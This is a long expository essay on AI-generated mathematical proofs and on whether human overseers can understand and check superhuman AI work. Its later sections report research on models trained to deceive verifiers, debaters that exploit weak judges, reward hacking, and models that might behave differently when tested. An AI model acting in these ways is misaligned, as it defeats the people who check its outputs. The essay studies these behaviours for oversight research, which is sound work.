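2. Show that this combination stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x, throughout stretches that run from Y to Y^1.5. Such stretches must exist for arbitrarily large Y.
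3. If some zero had a real part above ½, its wave would eventually break through the ceiling in one of these stretches. So there are no such zeros.
4. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. Since there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

Steps 3 and 4 use methods that specialists understand well, and nearly all the difficulty is in step 2. The idea for step 2 comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so this puts an upper limit on the number of solutions.

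Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent to being "zero many times over". Alpöge and Claude imitated this property with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √x theta lifts, or about a thousand when x is a million. The proof needs deep results about the symmetries of number systems to control these chains.

The proof may combine familiar ingredients in a new way. Tony Zador argues that mathematicians have so far found nothing in it that required a new type of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares Claude's approach with the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. That comparison seems too strong, because the suggestion about the length of the chain is an idea that a number theorist can state and admire. But if Zador is right about the ingredients, specialists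 could learn the proof without first learning an unfamiliar theory, and the difficulty would be its breadth. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge admits to having little mastery of some of it.

### Attempts to explain it

The outline explains why an upper bound on the sum would prove the hypothesis, but not why the bound holds. The longest attempt at a full account stops at about the same point. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, both written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and a main inequality, which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses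 in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright.

The Lean proof covers everything, so these gaps do not put the theorem in doubt. They are the parts of the machine's argument that Rubinstein and three AI systems had not yet put into ordinary mathematics after two days. The draft is presented as a working guide and already includes one simple case in full.

Other accounts followed quickly. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom extended the method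 to whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized as part of it. Extending a method is usually good evidence that someone understands it, but the evidence is weaker when AI does much of the work.

Accounts written by AI need separate checking, because a Lean certificate applies only to the code, and an English text about the code can be wrong even when the code is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof, but every later explanation of it could have the same problem.

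Buzzard told The Register on 24 November, a day before the rewriting appeared, that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. The rewriting alone does not resolve his point. No mathematician had read it through when it appeared. Dehaye says it is much shorter but still not a proof he would call elegant, and notes that at one point it relies on a positive number it never computes. In De Toffoli and Duede's view, a result in this state does not yet have a proof.

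### A first proof is only an upper bound

The 17.5 million lines and the compact edition's 76,000 lines of code are only upper bounds on the length of the shortest proof, so neither is good evidence that the theorem needs a long one. Nobody has proved more than a trivial lower bound, because the known methods for doing so work only for systems much weaker than Lean.

The count also depends on what Mathlib contains. If its maintainers added the theories that Claude had to build, the proof would get shorter without any new idea, but no easier for a reader who hadn't learned those theories.

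The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact edition, which is the shortest version. Comments don't account for the difference, because the ratio is about the same when we count only code. Someone who wants to understand the argument would do better to start with the readable edition. Minimizing the number of lines produces a different proof from the one people would choose to study, much as the Sheffer stroke makes logic compact but hard to read.

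Mathematicians have greatly shortened some long proofs but not others. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap in it, that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and decades of work on simplifying it have not produced a version that a person could read in a month.

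Some AI proofs are short from the start. On 2 December 2026, twelve days after the Riemann release, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place. Similarly, any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions maps some line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the one containing only zero.

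*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Claude's paper answers the problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, and that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo's counterexample for a more general class of spaces, published in 1987, took about a hundred pages.

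The length of a five-page paper in ordinary mathematics can't be compared directly with that of 76,000 lines of Lean, and a short paper may not make clear why its construction works, but an expert can read five pages in an afternoon and try to find out. Simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis also appeared within days of the first. Of these three results, only the Riemann proof was too long for anyone to read when it appeared, so it is a poor guide to what AI proofs are usually like.

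### First proofs and right proofs

Three months before this situation arose, Terence Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a major theorem whose proof a computer had verified but nobody could explain. The warning appears in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians.

The essay starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and expands it each time it proves inadequate. That goal alone produces many wrong proofs, so someone must also verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone must explain it. Even a clear proof contributes little until other mathematicians digest it and use its ideas in their own work. Finally, the best results enter textbooks, in a process Tao calls canonicalization. Mathematicians give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof",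 restate it in its natural generality and connect it to neighbouring results.

The Riemann proof passed the first two stages in a day and has been at the third ever since. Tao expects many results to get stuck like this as AI makes proofs abundant, and calls the effect "proof indigestion". In the past, solving a hard problem usually meant developing a technique that students then learned, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress in understanding. AI can now produce solutions without anyone developing or learning a technique, so Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs.

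Tao considers canonicalization the most valuable stage, partly because many applications become possible only after it. AI depends on it too, since the models learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries putting into good form. He also doubts that polished writing is enough. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to show the reader where to slow down, for example with an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Tao learned this from Jean Bourgain's papers, which frustrated him when he was young but taught him how Bourgain thought. AI-written proofs can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

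Tao thinks canonicalization is also the stage that AI tools are least able to speed up. The rewriting by Sernau and Claude counts somewhat against this, because finding the right proof largely involves reorganizing definitions and replacing clumsy arguments, and they did much of this in five days. Tao has underestimated AI before. Zador recalls him saying in October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicting that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. But part of Tao's reason does not depend on how capable the models are. A proof becomes the standard one when mathematicians agree to teach it and build on it, which they can't do until they understand it.

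## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

Someone who understands a result should be able to apply it to a new case, which experimenters can test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how Michie based a classification of learning machines on this idea in 1988. A weak learner improves at its task as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people, who then do better on new cases than they would have by studying the data alone.

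### New chess ideas for four grandmasters

Chess masters had already picked up some of AlphaZero's habits by studying its games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had also considered, and looked for a list of weights v that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

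$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's weights, makes most of them zero, so v depends on only a small part of the network's activity. Each v is a candidate concept whose meaning nobody has to know in advance. Positions in which v again separates AlphaZero's choice from a worse one serve as examples of the concept.

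Many candidates were useless, because they matched ideas that players already had or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
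2. **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves but no label or explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

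| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies what looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

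Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of this concept have in common. They describe it loosely as using small tactical threats for long-term aims, and warn that this description may not capture it. Nobody can say exactly what the grandmaster learned from the examples.

The study had only four players and about a hundred answers, so the result is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. "Correct" also means only that a player chose AlphaZero's move. The experiment on grandmasters had no control group, which is a more serious problem. All the puzzles had surprising answers, so the players may have learned to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. When they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's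 games as a control, and those students improved much less.

The filters removed any concept that no student network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw those concepts. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of the chess knowledge in AlphaZero, but it can't show how much of the rest they could learn.

Much of what these networks have learned may not match any human concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no concept.

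### What Go professionals learned

Go provides a much larger sample, though not from a controlled experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The Go program KataGo estimated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. By this measure, the quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

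Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, a move that created a new sequence lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

Professionals could have achieved some of this by memorizing the programs' favourite openings. The study therefore looked at situations in which memory would be little help:

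- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice. These improved as well.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence of moves that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players who had memorized a sequence would be on their own as soon as the opponent left it. Their replies at those moments improved too.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting moves. They are weaker evidence of understanding, since a player can pick up a good habit from a program and apply it in new positions without knowing why it works. All the evaluations also came from KataGo, so a player who adopted the general style of such programs would score better even where the style made no real difference.

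An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to study what they had learned from. AlphaGo's games showed only its moves, and in the 19 months after its victory the professionals hardly improved. They began to improve after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. For any position, Leela Zero showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and a predicted continuation of the game. Male players doing their compulsory 18 to 24 months of military service at the time had little access to such programs and showed no similar improvement.

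The three researchers conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this explanation. Unlike AlphaGo, Leela Zero also let players try any move and see at once how much it lowered their chance of winning. Such feedback could improve a player's judgement without explaining anything, and a 54 per cent chance of winning is not a reason for a move. The soldiers are an imperfect comparison group because they could also play at most one tournament a month.

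The gains were limited to roughly the first 50 moves by each player. After that, professionals were as far behind the program as they had been before AlphaGo. The researchers suggest that middle-game positions are too complex, and too different from game to game, for players to find lessons that carry over.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Grandmasters and Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the machines had found. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues instead gave people the rules that a program had learned. People classified new examples better after reading the rules, which was the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning in Michie's sense.

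Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) then asked in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* whether such rules could also do harm. They used noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about islands and resources so that participants wouldn't recognize it. Everyone answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on nine positions with the correct answers, and then answered 15 more. During practice, one group also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

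In these rules, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one pair.

A program given only the legal moves and the definition of a win can learn an equivalent rule, which is to make a move after which no reply prevents a win. This rule needs fewer concepts, but anyone following it has to check every reply. The concept of a pair replaces that search with a quick count, much as a lemma can shorten a proof.

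Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps people only if it meets two conditions, which they call a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough to learn, as measured by how many alternative sets of rules of the same kind a learner might have to consider. It must also take clearly less mental work to apply than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Participants who received explanations inside this window did significantly better than those who learned alone, while those whose explanations fell outside it did significantly worse, even though the rules were correct. An explanation can therefore be true and complete and still leave people worse off, even in a game that children play.

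Language models can now write such explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a strategy without explanations, with explanations from an automated system built on language models, or with concise explanations by human experts. The experts' explanations helped learners who started out stronger. The automated ones did not measurably help anyone, although they had received higher ratings for quality.

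### Training models to be easy to check

Another approach is to change the machine so that it produces work people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They had noticed that when they trained a language model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, its written solutions became harder to check. People working under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

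Their remedy was a game based on the theory of interactive proofs:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model plays a "helpful" prover, which earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The larger model also plays a "sneaky" prover, which earns a reward for wrong solutions that fool the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

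As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the game's only verifier was a small model. This matters because small models are far cheaper than human judges. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

Training the helpful prover to be legible also meant that it gained less accuracy than a model trained only for correct answers. And every problem in the experiment had a solution short enough for a schoolchild, so the game could only bring out explanations that already existed. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems whose solutions may all be long.

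Later work has mostly trained models through debate, with similar successes and failures. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

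### Judging debates and advisers

Carro and colleagues also ran the largest recent trial with human judges, published in October 2026. It had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each question, a participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

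Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In an arrangement called consultancy, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that was assigned either the true statement or the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change.

Debate helped, but judges still chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The debate group also began ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues tested judges on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether the judges learned something about the topic or only settled the question in front of them. The best result, 65.3 per cent, came from combining several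 people's answers in a weighted vote.

Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed the answer, minorities that were right gave in more often than minorities that were wrong, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In panels of different kinds of judges, minorities that were wrong gave in more often.

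Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between people beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

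Consultancy may also look worse in these trials than it would in real life, because the adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the 2023 trial came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, which an honest adviser wouldn't do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having a stronger model give its own answer and a critic challenge it, and still finds an advantage for debate. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but in every game the rate fell as the stronger system improved.

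### Feeling convinced

A debate judge may respond to the quality of an argument or only to its persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points more, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

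AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The shift that AI had caused was down to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

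These were policy questions without agreed answers, and the AI was instructed to persuade, so the experiments don't measure how often people end up believing something false. But the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. People who feel they understand something after a long AI explanation therefore have little reason to trust that feeling until they have tried a new case on their own, as the grandmasters had to.

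## Whether superhuman insights can always be distilled for human overseers

An overseer has to decide whether an AI system's output is correct and safe to act on. This would be much easier if someone could always turn the system's insights into explanations that people can follow. Chess grandmasters and Go professionals have learned some of what machines found, but several writers argue that such explanations aren't always possible.

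### Exact explanations and simple ones

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an exact explanation of a complex system's decision is too large for a person to grasp, while a simpler one is inaccurate because it leaves something out.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant after weighing 200 facts about them. A record of every calculation would be exact but useless to the applicant. The explanation "Your debts are too high" is easy to understand, but the model may have approved someone else with the same debts.

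Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the second half of the dilemma into a theorem. It uses these definitions:

- An AI system is a function f that gives an output for every input.
- An explanation is another function g that approximates f and that people can interpret.
- K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g for every input.
- People can interpret g if K(g) is at most some limit k, which stands for how much complexity they can handle.

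The complexity gap theorem states that, for some fixed number c,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ne g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input that nobody will ever use. K(f) can also be far smaller than the system. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned without any human games. The rules of the game, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its network. By Rao's definitions, a program that repeats the training is a short and perfect explanation of AlphaZero, although nobody would learn any chess by reading it. A program that repeats a language model's training would not be comparably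 short, because it would also have to contain the enormous amount of text the model learned from.

Another of Rao's theorems is false as stated, though it would be more worrying if it were true. Rao claims that for nearly every random yes-or-no function, any explanation noticeably shorter than the full list of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But a program could list the answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and give the more common of the remaining answers for all the others. It would be wrong on at most 20 per cent of inputs and be little more than 60 per cent as long as the list. The paper's calculation supports the theorem only for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the list.

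### The argument from self-reference

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that no set of readable rules can capture what makes language models valuable. Cheng reasons that if readable rules fully described a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a program that follows if-then rules written by specialists. But expert systems, which were most popular in the 1980s, were much weaker than language models.

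The failure of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote in the 1980s were not enough. A language model on a digital computer already follows a finite list of exact rules, made up of its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. That list is far too long to read, but the failure of the 1980s rules doesn't show that every shorter list would fail too.

Cheng then argues that a language model could not explain itself because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem limits what a system can prove, not what it can describe. Gödel's argument depends on arithmetic's ability to describe its own axioms and proofs. A program can also contain a complete description of itself, as Solovay's machine does.

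The halting problem limits self-knowledge, but an overseer usually asks about one answer, which the model computed in a fixed number of steps.

Cheng rejects two other routes. The first is to have a larger system explain the model, but then something would have to explain the larger system. This would matter if people had to trust the larger system, but they don't have to if they can check its explanation themselves. The second is for people and AI to work together, which Cheng says fails because neither can fully explain itself. But each could still explain the other, just as two people who can't see their own faces can describe each other's. Cheng also mentions Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility as a similar intuition, but doesn't rely on it.

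Only Cheng's point about size remains, and Yampolskiy had already made it. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still worth having because they can reveal dangerous blind spots.

### What an overseer needs to know

An applicant who was refused a loan usually wants the reason for that decision. The bank can run its model again with the applicant's debt reduced by £5,000. If the model approves the loan, "you would have got it with £5,000 less debt" is short and exactly true. Rao's theorem doesn't apply, because this explanation isn't meant to reproduce the model's other decisions. The explanation also leaves a lot out, such as whether the model treats similar applicants alike.

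Rao considers explanations that only have to work near one input. If the output hardly changes in that neighbourhood, a single number describes it well enough. Rao claims that explanations also stay very short in larger neighbourhoods, but the proof does not count the space needed to store a different answer for each part of the neighbourhood.

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know that the risk of disaster is low enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing a system's structure can make such a risk easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

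This shortcut works only if the three failures are independent. If one hidden cause can produce all three together, the true risk could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. Checking for independence requires some understanding of how the parts of the system affect each other, though much less than a full explanation.

Whether an overseer can tolerate a slightly inaccurate explanation depends on which cases it gets wrong. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error, and an explanation with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in some cases. Suppose a simplified account of a model agrees with it on all but one in a million requests, and the model handles a billion requests a day. The account is then wrong a thousand times a day. This may not matter if the mistakes are scattered among film recommendations, but it matters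 a great deal if they occur when the model could do harm without anyone noticing.

Testing has the same weakness. A million random tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. The same model could still fail 3,000 times a day. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could fail more often than that.

### Whether people can learn anything that can be understood

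In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can come to understand anything that can be understood. His argument starts from the universality of computation. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program that any computer can run, so another mind could have more speed and memory than ours but no fundamentally different abilities. People can also add both with technology. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a further sense, because they can create new explanations and concepts without limit.

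If Deutsch is right, people can understand whatever an AI system understands. Results that have no explanation wouldn't contradict this, since the AI would only have calculated them and wouldn't understand them either.

But being able to run any program isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could carry out a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning why its answer is right. The argument therefore depends on Deutsch's further claim about creativity, which is a philosophical position with no proof. The history of mathematics gives that claim some support, because students now learn in a year concepts that took centuries to develop. The argument also sets no limit on how long understanding might take, and an overseer may have only hours to decide.

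People can save time by dividing up the checking. About ninety people and their coding agents found the faults in Masullo's 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis. Dividing the checking works well when each part contains a clear claim that the other parts can rely on.

Behaviour is harder to divide. The Alignment Research Center's essay gives the example of someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive, and so examines a network one neuron at a time. They would find nothing even in a deceptive network, because the deception would come from how the neurons work together. The pieces must therefore be both simple and unable to combine into something harmful.

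### A reading budget

The three versions of the Riemann proof allow a rough estimate of how much dividing the reading among a team can help. The estimate assumes that a trained reader gets through 300 lines of Lean an hour, a common pace for reviewing ordinary code, and reads for six hours a day, 250 days a year. It also assumes that a team of 20 can split the lines evenly and never needs to meet.

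| Version | Lines | Hours of reading | One person | Team of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 17.5 million | 58,333 | 39 years | 1.9 years |
| Readable edition, code only | 300,000 | 1,000 | 8 months | 8 days |
| Compact edition, code only | 76,000 | 253 | 2 months | 2 days |

At 300 lines an hour, the rewriting cut the reading time from a career to a few months. But that rate is optimistic for dense mathematics. At one line a minute, reading takes five times as long, and one person would need about ten months to read the compact edition.

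These hours cover only reading. After two days, each of the 20 people would have read only 3,800 lines of the compact edition. That is enough to check the proof, because each person can assume the results proved elsewhere. But nobody on the team would know why the theorem is true. To find out, they would have to explain their parts to each other, and most would first need to learn number theory that even Alpöge has not fully mastered.

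However, a number theorist can learn a good deal from a two-page outline of a proof without reading any of the Lean code. Understanding depends on finding the few steps that matter, and the number of lines is a poor guide to how hard those steps are to find.

How fast new results arrive also matters. OpenAI's models took about three hours for each of its 722 October articles. If an expert needs ten hours to read each one, reading them all would take one person nearly five years.

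### The no-coincidence principle

Reading time is a problem only if there is an explanation to read. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) gives some reason to expect one. In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements*, he argues for the principle that whenever a mathematical statement is both surprising and true, something explains it.

For example, mathematicians are confident that π is normal, although nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11 per cent of its digits instead of 10 per cent, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless something caused it, and there is no sign of anything that could.

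One surprising pattern in the prime numbers did turn out to have an explanation. Apart from 2, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Surprisingly, as we count upward, the primes with remainder 3 are nearly always ahead, and the others first overtake them at 26,861. The two groups balance only if we also give some weight to the squares of primes. Every odd square leaves a remainder of 1, so the squares use up part of that group's share. This explanation came long before a complete proof. The known proof assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which AI has now proved, and a further hypothesis about the zeros, which the new proof doesn't cover.

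Gowers limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, because anyone who looks at enough facts will find coincidences, such as the matching twelfth decimal digits of π and e. Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center, suggests counting statements instead of judging how natural they are. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck, and only a number well above ten would need a reason. The bits of Ω, which Chaitin calls "true for no reason", don't violate the principle either, since it isn't surprising for any one of them to be 0 or 1.

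### The computational conjecture

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems safe, published an exact version of the principle in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper considers reversible circuits C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. These circuits are built from small gates whose effects can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The property P(C) holds when no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

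For a circuit without any special structure, this would be astonishing. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of ending in n zeros, so the chance that none of them does is about

$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits and about a million inputs to consider. We would expect 1,024 of them to give outputs that end in ten zeros. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

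Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones, and this sentence is a complete explanation. The conjecture is that there is always an explanation of some kind. It states that there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a text w as input, and meets two conditions:

1. If C has the property, some text w, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, makes V accept.
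2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no text makes V accept.

The text w plays the part of a reason, and V checks it. The second condition stops V from accepting everything.

A reason in this sense can be weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases could break the property, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that the circuit has the property is about 37 per cent. V has to accept "the first n bits don't matter" as a reason, because some circuits of this kind have the property and no better reason. It will therefore accept some circuits that lack the property.

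### What would refute it

A refutation would have to show that every efficient checker either misses some circuit that has the property, whatever text it is given, or accepts more than 1 per cent of random circuits.

The conjecture would be extremely hard to refute. If the second condition required V to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. So if NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, as long as few random circuits have the property. Given that assumption, refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The center thinks that even if the conjecture is true, ZFC probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

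The estimate of how unlikely the property is could also be wrong. It treats a random circuit as a random rearrangement of its inputs. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart, but *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this as wide open, since a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Hilton considers it very unlikely that many random circuits have the property, but says the center would have to abandon its conjecture if they did. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a weaker version that counts only the random circuits without the property.

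For now, most of the evidence has to come from particular cases. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano argues that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment in mathematics and physics. His claim is encouraging but probably too strong, since the four-colour theorem still has no explanation that satisfies everyone and some small Busy Beaver machines remain puzzling.

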